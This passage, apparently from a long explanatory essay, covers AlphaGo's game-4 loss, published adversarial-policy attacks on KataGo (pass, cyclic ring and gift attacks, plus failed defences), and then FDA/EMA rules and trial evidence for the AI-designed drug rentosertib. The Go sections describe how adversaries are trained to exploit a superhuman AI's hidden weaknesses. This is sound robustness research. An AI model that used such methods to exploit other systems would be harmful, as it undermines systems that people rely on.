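Hassabis said at the press conference that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game and, by its own estimate, was doing very well (Lee and Park, *I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world*). Then Lee Sedol, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones in the centre with move 78. AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, its position collapsed, and it resigned after move 180.

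In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a participant recalls Hassabis saying in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of this move at less than 1 in 10,000. The search's bonus for trying a move is proportional to this probability. If two moves have equal evaluations, the search will visit one with a probability of 20% about 2,000 times before it first tries one with a probability of 0.01%. AlphaGo's confidence before move 78 therefore rested almost entirely on simulations in which Lee played somewhere else.

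AlphaGo had found move 37 despite a similarly low estimate. But that move, a shoulder hit in an open area, depended on a broad judgement of the position, while the fight in the centre of game four depended on exact calculation. KataGo's developer says that exact calculation is still the weakest point of Go programs, and that top professionals can occasionally calculate such fights better than the best programs.

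Winning a game does not prove that a particular move was sound, whether it is AlphaGo's move 37 or Lee's move 78, a wedge. In a forum thread, apetresc (2016) asked whether the wedge would have worked if AlphaGo had answered on a neighbouring point. Lee might then have had to save his stones by winning a ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone, and AlphaGo was better placed to win it. Move 78 may have been brilliant mainly because it was so hard for AlphaGo to answer.

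David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, cancelled the team's sightseeing for the next day so they could find out what had gone wrong. According to Hurley, they found no bugs. The program had run as its builders intended. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, later said that the only bug was Lee's ingenious move.

Silver told reporters after the game that it is hard to say where the holes in AlphaGo's knowledge will be, because it learns for itself. beSUCCESS reports him saying that the team had come to Seoul partly because "it’s hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". Self-play is especially likely to miss a hole of this kind. If a program hardly ever considers a certain type of move, it will hardly ever play that move against itself, so even millions of games may contain few tests of the right reply. AlphaGo's 494 wins against weaker programs had not exposed the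 problem either.

### The hundred delusions

The team called these persistent errors of evaluation "delusions" and collected 100 positions in which they occurred. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says that AlphaZero, once trained, judged all 100 correctly without extra training aimed at them. It corrected more of the errors as it played more games against itself. When the team restarted the training from new random weights, the same delusions disappeared in roughly the same order.

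That last detail makes the result more convincing, since it suggests that the improvement came from the training method and not from one lucky run. The team also didn't train AlphaZero on the 100 positions. If they had, a perfect score might have meant only that it had memorised them.

Still, 100 positions make a small test. A program that misjudged 1% of positions like these would have a 37% chance of getting all 100 right, and a Go game can easily last 150 moves. A bigger limitation is that the team chose the positions because an earlier program had made mistakes in them. The test could therefore show whether AlphaZero had inherited known errors, but it was a poor way to look for new ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that exploited serious weaknesses in KataGo, which builds on AlphaZero's methods.

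## How can a program that beats champions lose to a simple trick?

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it plays better than human champions. In 2022 researchers trained a second program that beat KataGo in 97% of their games, even though the second program loses to amateurs. Wins against champions are good evidence of a program's average-case performance, which is how well it plays in the positions that usually come up. A program that does well on average can still have poor worst-case performance, which is how it plays in the positions that suit it least. Measuring worst-case performance requires searching for those positions.

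### An opponent with a single purpose

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and nine colleagues, reports the experiment. The researchers froze a recent version of KataGo, the victim, so that it could not learn from its losses. A program like KataGo normally improves by playing against itself and learning from the moves of both sides. The adversary instead played against the frozen victim and learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

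The adversary also looked ahead differently from KataGo. KataGo's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo does. The adversary's search instead ran each position through the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The adversary could query the network on any position but had no access to its weights. During games, it could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

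The adversary started from random weights, and a program that loses every game to a champion learns little about how to win. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually gave KataGo more search.

There were good reasons to expect the attack to fail. In self-play, a program already faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, and some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The researchers chose KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to exploit.

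The first weakness found was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo used have no such step. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo scored no points for the territory around those stones. This pass attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the pass attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

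### The ring of stones

When the researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, the new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's actual play. Understanding this weakness requires knowing how capturing works. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. The empty points a group touches are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one.

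*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer on a discussion site, describes the attack step by step. The attacker builds a small group, barely able to survive, in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring and starts filling its liberties. KataGo could still save the ring at this stage, but it tends to play elsewhere. The attacker fills the last liberty and captures the ring, which usually decides the game.

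For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

More search helps KataGo against this cyclic attack, but no practical amount would make the attack fail. The attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary, using only 600 visits, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version. At 10 million visits, which take KataGo more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 84%).

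The adversary's training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's, so it might simply have become a better Go player. To check, the researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, and even novices could beat it. The results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors: amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. A rating scale can't represent this loop, because it gives each player a single number and predicts every result from the difference between two players' numbers.

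### Why does the network misjudge a ring?

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. To count a large group's liberties, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. For example, if the count from the east is three and the current stone has one liberty of its own, the network passes a count of four to the west. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, the count can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again, so a group in serious danger seems to have plenty.

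A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Training did little to teach the network such a method, because large rings of this kind are rare. Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

The best evidence for this account comes from editing board positions. When Wu broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Wu put the chance that the account is broadly right at over 70%. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another participant objected that the account was guesswork about a black box, and Wu agreed that it was "not proven".

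After the attack had succeeded, the researchers also looked inside the network. They compared its activity on two positions, one with a ring and one where changing a single stone broke the ring. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. This narrows down where the error arises, but it doesn't establish what the network is calculating there.

Any Go player can see how the trick captures the stones: a group without liberties comes off the board. People therefore understood this mechanism well before they understood the process inside KataGo that allows it to happen, and explanations of that process are still partly conjecture.

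### From one program to others, and to people

The researchers also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a weak amateur who beats the adversary, commented on the explainer that even these low rates are strange. Someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would rate among the world's best 250 players, and ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human.

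Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and another member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. *Human games*, a collection on the project's website, records 14 wins in 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. In one win on KGS, Pelrine gave the bot a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

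Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, while the adversary won only 6.1%. The adversary's search used KataGo to predict Leela Zero's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Pelrine understood the aim of the attack and could adapt it. The adversary's low win rates therefore don't show that the other programs were safer than KataGo. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a Chinese program whose network is not public.

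### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove a weakness that people can describe in a paragraph. In each case they trained a new adversary against the improved program, because a defence that stops only the old attack is of little use against an attacker who can adapt.

#### Training on known attack positions

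KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%. Further training, with 8% as much compute as the defended program's training, raised the adversary's win rate to 92%, using only a slight variant of the old strategy.

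The attack's win rate depends on how much search KataGo uses. Against the December 2023 network, a retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, but only 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but a different adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

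Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" on the December 2023 network, which doesn't use a ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo would then need to capture one back. But Go forbids any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board, and the recapture would repeat one. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. The gift makes no sense even without that rule, and the network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids as part of its input. This network is already superhuman at 64 visits, but the attack won 91% of games against it at 512 visits. The attack works less well against deeper search.

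#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine cycles. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained against. The final adversary still beat the final KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

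A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, again used a cyclic attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the defended program's compute. Humans see only slight differences between the variants, in the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it, and find them all about equally easy to defend against. But the network's training against one variant carried over poorly to the next.

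The hardened program had also become weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of games against the 2022 version of KataGo it started from. Judging the two by their results in normal games would have favoured the older version, even though it was easier to exploit.

#### A different kind of network

The third defence tested Wu's suspicion that the convolutional design was at fault. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which every point of the board can exchange information directly with every other point. It learned entirely from its own games. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adapted cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

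| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
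| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute shares come from Tseng and colleagues, who revised the original adversary's share from 14% to 10%. Each share includes all the compute used on the adversary's predecessors. The shares are low except for the attack on the transformer program, because that program had only a short training run of its own.

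The transformer result counts against the idea that convolution alone causes the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. In self-play, a program's only opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the games contain few examples that would correct the mistake. Wu's point about the rarity of rings fits both explanations equally well.

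Defending against any one known attack took little compute. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training a Go program against enough attacks might make it fully robust, if someone finds a faster way to produce them.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Later work has concentrated on the network's design. In 2025 Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They took 24 openings with a ring already on the board and had the original cyclic adversary play each one 30 times. The adversary succeeded in 70% of the games against a purely convolutional network and in 24% against the combined network.

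That is a large improvement on a narrow test. Both networks had learned from a million human games rather than from self-play, and the adversary had no chance to adapt to either. KataGo's first defence cut the original adversary's win rate to zero, but a retrained adversary overcame it.

KataGo has now moved to transformers. According to the project's update notes, the July 2026 release was the first official one to support them, and the main training run began switching its self-play to them in late August. The strongest network on the project's rating list is now a transformer. The notes describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but this refers to average-case performance. Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo networks only up to the one from May 2024, and their own transformer was much weaker than KataGo's. Their result gives reason to expect that the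 new networks still have the flaw, but only training a new adversary against them could show whether they do.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, explaining that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). KataGo won the first game, and Shin won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

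Shin seems to have won by playing good Go. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes a faultless opening sequence of more than 50 moves in the second game, followed by a fight in the centre in which Shin cut a large white group in two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in the third game Shin concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. The result surprised experts, some of whom had thought that as many as six stones might be needed. But three games are a small sample, and Shin did not claim he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

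With a two-stone handicap, the best human player narrowly beats a top Go program, but an amateur who knows the trick could give an earlier KataGo bot nine stones and still win. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that such programs don't deserve the word "superhuman", because strong human players could beat the best of them. In the long argument in the comments, a critic replied that the title was misleading, because the humans were carrying out a strategy that a computer had found through a great deal of computation.

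The author compared this with preparing for a chess match. If a player studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer and finds a hole in one of his openings, people still credit the player with the win. The critic thought the player's level of access mattered, and doubted that someone who had queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times could take the credit. The author's better point doesn't depend on who gets the credit. Probably only another top grandmaster could exploit a flaw that a computer found in Carlsen's play, whereas KataGo's flaw is simple enough for a much weaker player to exploit.

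To capture this difference, Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could never take over partway through a game and reliably get a much better result. An observer who knows how the game will go picks the moment, but the person taking over doesn't know this. KataGo fails this test badly. Against the cyclic attacks, an amateur could take over and capture the small group inside the ring before the ring falls, and against the gift attack, an amateur would not offer the gift.

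Two facts limit the practical importance of the attacks. Large rings are rare in ordinary play, so someone who uses KataGo to study normal games will seldom meet the problem, though an opponent can still build a ring on purpose. Finding the attack also required a copy of the victim program that the researchers could query freely, but using the attack does not require one, as the wins against FineArt show.

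KataGo is therefore superhuman in its average-case performance but not in its worst case, at least in the versions that the researchers attacked. The disagreement is partly about what "superhuman" means, but the distinction matters to anyone who relies on such a program where opponents could gain by making it fail.

### What ordinary games could not reveal

Suppose that large rings came up in 0.1% of ordinary games and that KataGo lost every one of them. Its win rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A series of 60 games, as long as AlphaGo Master's winning streak, would have about a 94% chance of containing no ring. Even when a ring did appear, the opponent would have to attack it, and few players would try to capture a group that looked safe. The flaw would therefore have almost no effect on the record of wins. Neither more self-play nor a test on known errors like AlphaGo's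 hundred delusions would probably have exposed it either.

The flaw was partly known before the attack. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu recalls that the problem with rings was first noticed around 2020 or 2021, and that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudged the same positions. KataGo had been widely used for play and analysis since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had turned the weakness into a way to win. The adversary learned to do that from random weights, with no information about rings and no theory of how the network worked. Its training was itself a long series of outcome checks, aimed at making KataGo lose.

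Adversarial search can prove that a weakness exists, but not that none is left. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, the ninth-round adversary won 59% of its games against the hardened KataGo at 4,096 visits. One of the new adversaries won only 4% at the same setting, and further training brought no improvement. Someone who had tried only that new adversary might have concluded that the defence had nearly worked.

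## What must be shown before an AI-designed drug is accepted?

Regulators judge a drug by its effects and do not ask how the company found the molecule. They decide beforehand what evidence the company must produce, because a drug can't be tested on patients as freely as KataGo could be tested in games. Researchers could search for KataGo's weaknesses by making it play thousands of games, and its losses used only computer time.

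### What the law requires

In the United States, a company must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) reproduces the legal definition, which calls for adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. These investigations need a suitable control group and safeguards against bias, such as randomisation and blinding. The FDA must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks.

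A company can meet the standard with several such trials, or with one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Strong confirmatory evidence might come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or from trials of approved drugs that work in the same way. Without strong confirmatory evidence, the single trial has to be highly persuasive.

How well scientists understand a drug's mechanism can affect how persuasive its trial must be. Under the usual rule, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. The FDA warns that this may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, for example because scientists do not understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well.

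Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and 90% of the drugs that work pass their trials, along with 2.5% of those that don't. If half the drugs work, 450 of them pass along with about 12 useless ones, so about 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. If only one drug in ten works, 90 pass along with about 22 useless ones, and the useless share rises to 20%. Lowering the 2.5% to 0.5% would reduce that share to about 5%, provided the trials were made large enough that 90% of the working drugs still passed.

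### Rules for AI models

The FDA also has a draft guidance on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which draws on its experience with more than 300 submissions that included AI. The guidance applies when a model produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it explicitly excludes drug discovery. A company would therefore have to defend a model that replaced some of the animal tests on its molecule, but not the model that generated the molecule.

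The draft proposes seven steps for assessing a model's credibility, meaning whether there is enough evidence to trust it for one particular use. In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home.

1. Define the question. Which participants do not need to stay in hospital?
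2. Define the context of use. The model alone will decide, based on each participant's characteristics and laboratory results.
3. Assess the risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. Both are high here.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, including a description of the model and its training data, and tests on data that played no part in its development.
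5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use. If it is not, the company can add other evidence, improve the model, put more safeguards around it, or give up the idea.

A model carries less risk when the decision also rests on other evidence. In the FDA's second example, a vision system checks whether drug vials contain the right volume. A mistake could have serious consequences, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

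The FDA acknowledges that people may find it difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. It therefore asks developers for a detailed account of how they built the model, and for its performance on independent data, with confidence intervals. Testing on independent data is an outcome check on the model itself, and it too has a verification range. The FDA warns that performance can change when new inputs differ from the training data.

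In its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reasons that AI in drug discovery can have a low regulatory impact if poor performance affects only the developer. In that case, a bad model wastes the company's money on molecules that fail. But if the model's results form part of the evidence for the drug, the company should follow the stricter principles for non-clinical development.

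This reasoning works well for a molecule that does nothing. A harmful molecule can also hurt the first volunteers who take it, so the developer doesn't bear all the risk. But animal tests and cautious first doses are meant to protect volunteers from any new molecule, whether a person or an AI designed it.

EMA prefers transparent models for producing evidence, but may accept an opaque one if the developer shows that transparent models do not perform well enough. In that case, it wants the developer to use explanation methods where possible, such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. In a late-stage trial, the developer must freeze the model before anyone learns which patients received the drug. EMA does not accept a model that keeps learning during such a trial.

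The American rules were still unfinished in late 2026. In June the FDA's web page still marked its AI guidance as a draft, "not for implementation", and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* listed no final version as of 20 October. The FDA's July agenda includes a new document on checking AI software used in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026).

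EMA finalized its reflection paper in September 2024. The agency is now preparing more specific guidance on AI in clinical development, starting with a concept paper, according to its notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). In January, EMA and the FDA published ten shared principles for good AI practice. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, a law firm's summary, notes that the principles are not formal guidance.

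### How Insilico found the target and the molecule

The detailed account by Ren and colleagues shows that people made many of the decisions behind rentosertib's target and design, although Insilico Medicine describes both as "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence".

Insilico's program PandaOmics ranks genes by how promising their proteins look as drug targets. The researchers gave it molecular data from the tissue of patients with lung fibrosis, maps of how proteins interact, and text from scientific papers, grant applications and clinical trials. The program applies several methods and combines their scores. Some are fairly easy to follow, such as checking whether a gene is more active in diseased tissue. Others are harder to interpret, such as matrix factorisation, which compresses a large table of associations into a smaller set of hidden factors.

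The researchers limited the search to kinases, enzymes that regulate other proteins by attaching phosphate to them, and filtered the candidates for novelty and for whether a small molecule could act on them. The program ranked TNIK first among the top five candidates. Because this ranking covered only kinases that passed the filters, it does not show that TNIK is the best target for lung fibrosis.

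TNIK was new as a target for this disease, but an earlier study had found that an older TNIK inhibitor suppressed a fibrosis-related change in lung cancer cells. The researchers could also explain part of TNIK's high score. For example, its neighbours in the protein network were involved in forming myofibroblasts, the cells that produce scar tissue.

To test PandaOmics, its developers trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it could predict which targets the drug industry would turn to afterwards. This is an outcome check, but the outcome is the industry's interest in a target. A program could do well by predicting research trends, and most drugs that companies take into trials fail, so passing this test doesn't show that drugs against the predicted targets will work.

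A second program, Chemistry42, generated the molecules. Other scientists had already published crystal structures of TNIK. Insilico's researchers targeted the pocket where the enzyme binds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate, because blocking this pocket is an established way to stop a kinase. They chose which compounds to make based on novelty, ease of synthesis and chemical properties. Several blocked TNIK at very low concentrations, but the early compounds dissolved poorly, broke down quickly and inhibited liver enzymes that clear many other drugs. Further work on the same class of compounds led to rentosertib. The project took about 18 months from the search for a target to the choice of a candidate.

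| Step | What people can follow | What remains opaque | How researchers checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets | The data, the filters and each method's score | Why some of the learned methods favoured TNIK | Blocking TNIK in cells and animals, then trials in patients |
| Generating molecules | The chosen pocket and the chemical requirements | Why the model proposed these structures and not others | Measuring how strongly the compounds block the enzyme |
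| Choosing and improving compounds | The selection criteria and laboratory results | Relatively little | Tests of solubility, breakdown and effects on other enzymes |

The AI's opacity matters more in choosing the target than in designing the molecule. If Chemistry42 proposes a molecule that doesn't block TNIK, an enzyme test can reveal the mistake quickly. If TNIK is the wrong target, a molecule that blocks it perfectly can still do nothing for patients. Ren and colleagues note that a poor choice of target often leads to failure in phase 2, years later.

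### Tests in cells, animals and healthy volunteers

Ren and colleagues first tested whether rentosertib could stop lung cells from turning into myofibroblasts. The drug halved production of a protein that marks this change at concentrations of 50 to 79 nanomolar in cells from three patients with lung fibrosis, and at 79 to 320 nanomolar in cells from three healthy donors. In a standard line of lung cells, it did so at about 1/3,000 of the concentration that was toxic to half the cells.

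The researchers then scarred the lungs of male mice with bleomycin, a drug that damages lung tissue, and treated them for two weeks. The scarred area was more than 50% smaller than in untreated mice at the lowest dose of rentosertib, and more than 75% smaller at the two higher doses. Lung function also improved about as much as it did with nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease.

In a separate experiment, low doses of rentosertib and pirfenidone, another approved drug, improved lung function when given together. Rentosertib alone produced only a small improvement that was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). The same dose of rentosertib, 3 milligrams per kilogram twice a day, had clearly improved lung function in the first experiment, so results can evidently vary from one group of mice to another.

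Rentosertib also reduced kidney scarring in mice with a blocked ureter, which extends the evidence to another organ and another kind of injury. But the bleomycin mice developed scars within three weeks of a known injury, whereas the patients are mostly over 60 and have a disease of unknown cause that progresses over years. Other targets for the disease have seemed promising but failed to produce effective treatments.

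In the first human study, healthy volunteers received 100 micrograms of the drug intravenously, far too little to treat anyone, so that researchers could measure how the body handled it. A phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers followed. In one part, 40 people received a single dose of 10 to 120 milligrams or a placebo. In another, 24 people took 30, 60 or 120 milligrams or a placebo every day for a week.

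After a single dose on an empty stomach, the level of rentosertib in the blood peaked within about an hour and a half, then fell by half every 7 to 10 hours. A fatty meal lowered the peak by 37%. Ren and colleagues judged the drug safe and tolerable, and a separate phase 1 trial in China gave similar results. But only 18 of the 24 people in the week-long part took rentosertib, while the other six took a placebo. Their results could reveal common side effects that appear quickly, but not one that takes a month to develop.

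### The phase 2a trial

The first trial in patients enrolled 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis at 22 centres in China. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from the lead investigator's hospital, PUMCH, describes it as a 12-week double-blind trial. The investigators randomly assigned patients to four groups of about 18: placebo, 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. Patients continued their usual medicines, as *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes. The trial's primary endpoint was safety rather than whether the drug worked.

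The change in lung capacity, measured as forced vital capacity (FVC), attracted the most attention. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives an average gain of 98.4 millilitres in the 60-milligram group, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9. The placebo group lost an average of 20.3 millilitres, with an interval of −116.1 to 75.6.

The gain in the 60-milligram group is statistically distinguishable from zero, but that compares the patients only with their own earlier measurements. To judge the drug, we need the difference between the groups:

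98.4 − (−20.3) = 118.7 mL

The two confidence intervals extend 87.5 and 95.9 millilitres on either side of their averages. For independent groups, the margin of error for the difference is roughly

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from about −11 to 248 millilitres, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or with none. This is a rough calculation, and an analysis that adjusted for differences between patients at the start could give a narrower interval.

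The 60-milligram group was also one of three that received the drug. Even if all three doses were equally effective, the best group's average would be too high by about 0.85 standard errors, or nearly 40 millilitres here, because of the optimizer's curse. A reasonable answer is that researchers would expect the largest single dose to work best, but patients who took 30 milligrams twice a day received the same total amount.

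Patients who stop treatment early can distort the results of such a small trial. Suppose a group of 18 patients gains 80 millilitres on average, but one of them has lost 300. If that patient drops out and is left out of the analysis, the average rises to 102 millilitres. According to AJMC, liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that led patients to stop treatment, so dropouts might not be random.

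Insilico also revised the placebo group's average loss, from 62.3 millilitres in its 2024 announcement to 20.3 later. The earlier figure implied a difference of about 161 millilitres between the groups, so the revision removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. The reason for the change is unclear, though it might be a different way of handling missing measurements.

In another 12-week trial in the same disease, a few measurements made a large difference to the result. According to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Oral therapy GRI-0621 boosts lung function, repairs tissue in IPF*, patients on GRI-0621 gained 99 millilitres of FVC relative to placebo. When the researchers left out extreme readings, the gain fell to 54 millilitres.

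AJMC reports that the investigators called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive", although patients in the 60-milligram group reported improvements related to coughing.

PUMCH reports that the most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, each in 14.8% of patients. This percentage matches 8 out of 54 patients, and about 54 would have received rentosertib. PUMCH also reports that the side effects went away when patients stopped the drug and that there were no serious safety issues.

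The trial's published report is worded more cautiously. As quoted by Drug Discovery and Development, it describes rates of serious side effects related to treatment as "low and comparable" across the groups, which suggests that there were some. With about 18 patients per group, the trial was too small to compare these rates precisely. One serious reaction among 18 patients would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 27%.

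### Does it work by blocking TNIK?

If rentosertib does help patients, blocking TNIK may be only part of the reason. The drug also blocks other enzymes, including TGFBR1, one of the receptors for TGF-β, a signalling protein that is central to scarring.

Ren and colleagues tested TNIK's role more directly by reducing how much of it lung cancer cells made, without using the drug. This caused changes in gene activity similar to those caused by rentosertib. *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* reports that a different TNIK inhibitor, KY05009, reduced lung scarring in mice exposed to radiation. Both results support TNIK as a target, because it would be a coincidence if different ways of interfering with it all worked through other proteins.

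The phase 2a investigators also measured biomarkers, substances in the body that can indicate how a disease or treatment is progressing. Insilico Medicine says this exploratory analysis "further validated" the mechanism. That claim seems too strong, because biomarkers of scarring could improve if the drug slowed the disease in any way, including through TGFBR1. They can strengthen the case that rentosertib acts on scarring in people as it does in mice, but they cannot easily show which enzyme is responsible.

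A better test in patients would compare rentosertib with another TNIK inhibitor that has different side targets. If both drugs helped, the benefit would most likely come from inhibiting TNIK. The FDA would not need such a trial to approve rentosertib, because its standard concerns whether the drug works. But understanding the mechanism could help researchers predict which other patients might benefit.

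### What phase 3 adds

Patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial are treated for 52 weeks, more than four times as long as in phase 2a, so the first patient will not finish until about September 2027. The lead investigator estimates that the drug would be approved in 2029 or 2030 if the results are good.

The longer treatment period matters because the disease progresses over years. An improvement at 12 weeks might fade, or the drug might slow the decline by an amount that becomes clearer with time. A year of treatment also gives investigators a better chance to see whether the liver problems become more common or more serious. FVC after 52 weeks is an established endpoint for such trials. The phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, another drug for this disease, used it and succeeded at both doses tested.

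The phase 2a data allow a rough estimate of how many patients a conclusive trial needs. The confidence intervals imply that the change in FVC had a standard deviation of about 180 millilitres across patients. If the true benefit were 119 millilitres, a trial would need about 36 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Phase 2a had half that number, so it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a benefit of that size. If the true benefit were 60 millilitres, a trial would need about 140 patients per group, and more if results varied more between patients over a year.

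Phase 3 should also test the drug in a wider range of people. AJMC reported that the phase 2a investigators called for longer trials with a larger and more varied group of patients from around the world. For an American application that relies on a single trial, the FDA says in its 2026 draft that the results should be relevant to US medical practice and that a multi-region trial should include enough American patients. Insilico has planned a separate 60-patient phase 2a trial in the United States.

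Interactions with other medicines also need to be checked, because many patients already take pirfenidone or nintedanib. Pirfenidone lowers the amount of nerandomilast in the blood by about half. If something similar happened with rentosertib, a trial's average result could hide that some patients were receiving too little of the drug.

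## Do AI-designed drugs hold up in longer and larger trials?

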